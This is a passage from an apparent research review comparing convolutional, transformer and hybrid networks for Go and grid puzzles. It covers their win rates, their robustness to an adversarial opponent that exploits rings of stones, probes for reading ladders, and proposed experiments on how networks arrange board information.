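The last five networks have the same blocks and the same number of parameters, yet their win rates differ by up to 17 points, so comparing a single pair of networks is a poor basis for general claims about convolution or attention. The margins of error, about two points, reflect the number of test games but not the variation between training runs. All players had two seconds per move. The all-transformer network takes more than twice as long per position as the all-convolutional one, so it could search fewer positions, which partly explains its low win rate.

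For 19-by-19 Go, a ten-block hybrid and a ten-block convolutional network were trained on a million games between strong human players. The test for the known weakness to rings of stones used 24 starting positions that already contained a ring, each played 30 times against an opponent that exploits the weakness. The opponent succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid.

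This opponent had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer player lost 2.5% of games to an earlier opponent of this type, and 78% after that opponent had trained against it. The hybrid is more robust to an existing attack, but an opponent trained against the hybrid might still beat it. The convolutional network had learned from human games, so its failures also complicate the self-play explanation. Such rings may be too rare in both self-play and human games.

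Ju and colleagues also tested *ladders*, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a stone near the opposite corner. The researchers froze both networks and trained a probe, an extra output, to predict the result. The probe was right for 80.0% of ladders with the hybrid network and 59.2% with the convolutional network. They counted uncertain predictions as errors, so part of the gap could be due to a difference in confidence.

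The convolutional network's ten blocks contain 20 layers of 3-by-3 kernels, just enough for information to cross the board, so its lower score doesn't mean that the information couldn't arrive. But information from the far side would arrive only in the last layers, with little computation left to use it. The hybrid can connect distant points in its first transformer block. The networks therefore differ in how they relate points to each other, but both keep a vector for every point on the board. The probe doesn't test whether either network stores facts about a ladder at the ladder's own points.

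### Inferring a format from behaviour

Two networks can behave identically but store the same facts in different places. For example, one may be a copy of the other with its hidden units shuffled. High accuracy can therefore show that a network has information, especially if the answer must pass through a single memory, but not how the network arranges that information.

A network's mistakes can be more informative than its correct answers. In a maze, a network with slightly inaccurate coordinates should sometimes confuse cells on opposite sides of a wall, while one with a slightly inaccurate relational code should confuse cells joined by a short path. Researchers could check for these patterns without examining the network's internals by measuring both the straight-line distance and the path length from each wrong answer to the correct cell. This evidence would be indirect, because a network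 with good coordinates might still make errors along paths when it applies the moves.

To find out which property of a convolutional network produces its layout, researchers would have to change one property at a time and probe the resulting network. For example, they could shuffle the squares of every board in the same way before training. The network would still have local connections and shared weights, but neighbouring sites would hold unrelated squares. If information about each square stayed at the site where the input placed it, the layout would come from the input's arrangement and from skip connections that preserve it. If the information spread to other sites, the layout would depend on the match between the network's wiring and the game's geometry.

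Fixed mixing, by contrast, performs the same on average with or without the shuffle. Its table starts with random entries for all pairs of squares, and a shuffled table works equally well on shuffled boards. Its 87.4% on Sudoku shows that a network can solve hard grid puzzles without built-in information about which squares are neighbours.

Another experiment would keep the local connections but give every site its own weights. Separate probes, each reading one site, would then test whether information about a square stays at that square's site. A single probe used at every site would test whether the code is the same across the board. If the separate probes worked and the single probe failed, the network would have an image-like layout with a different code at each square.
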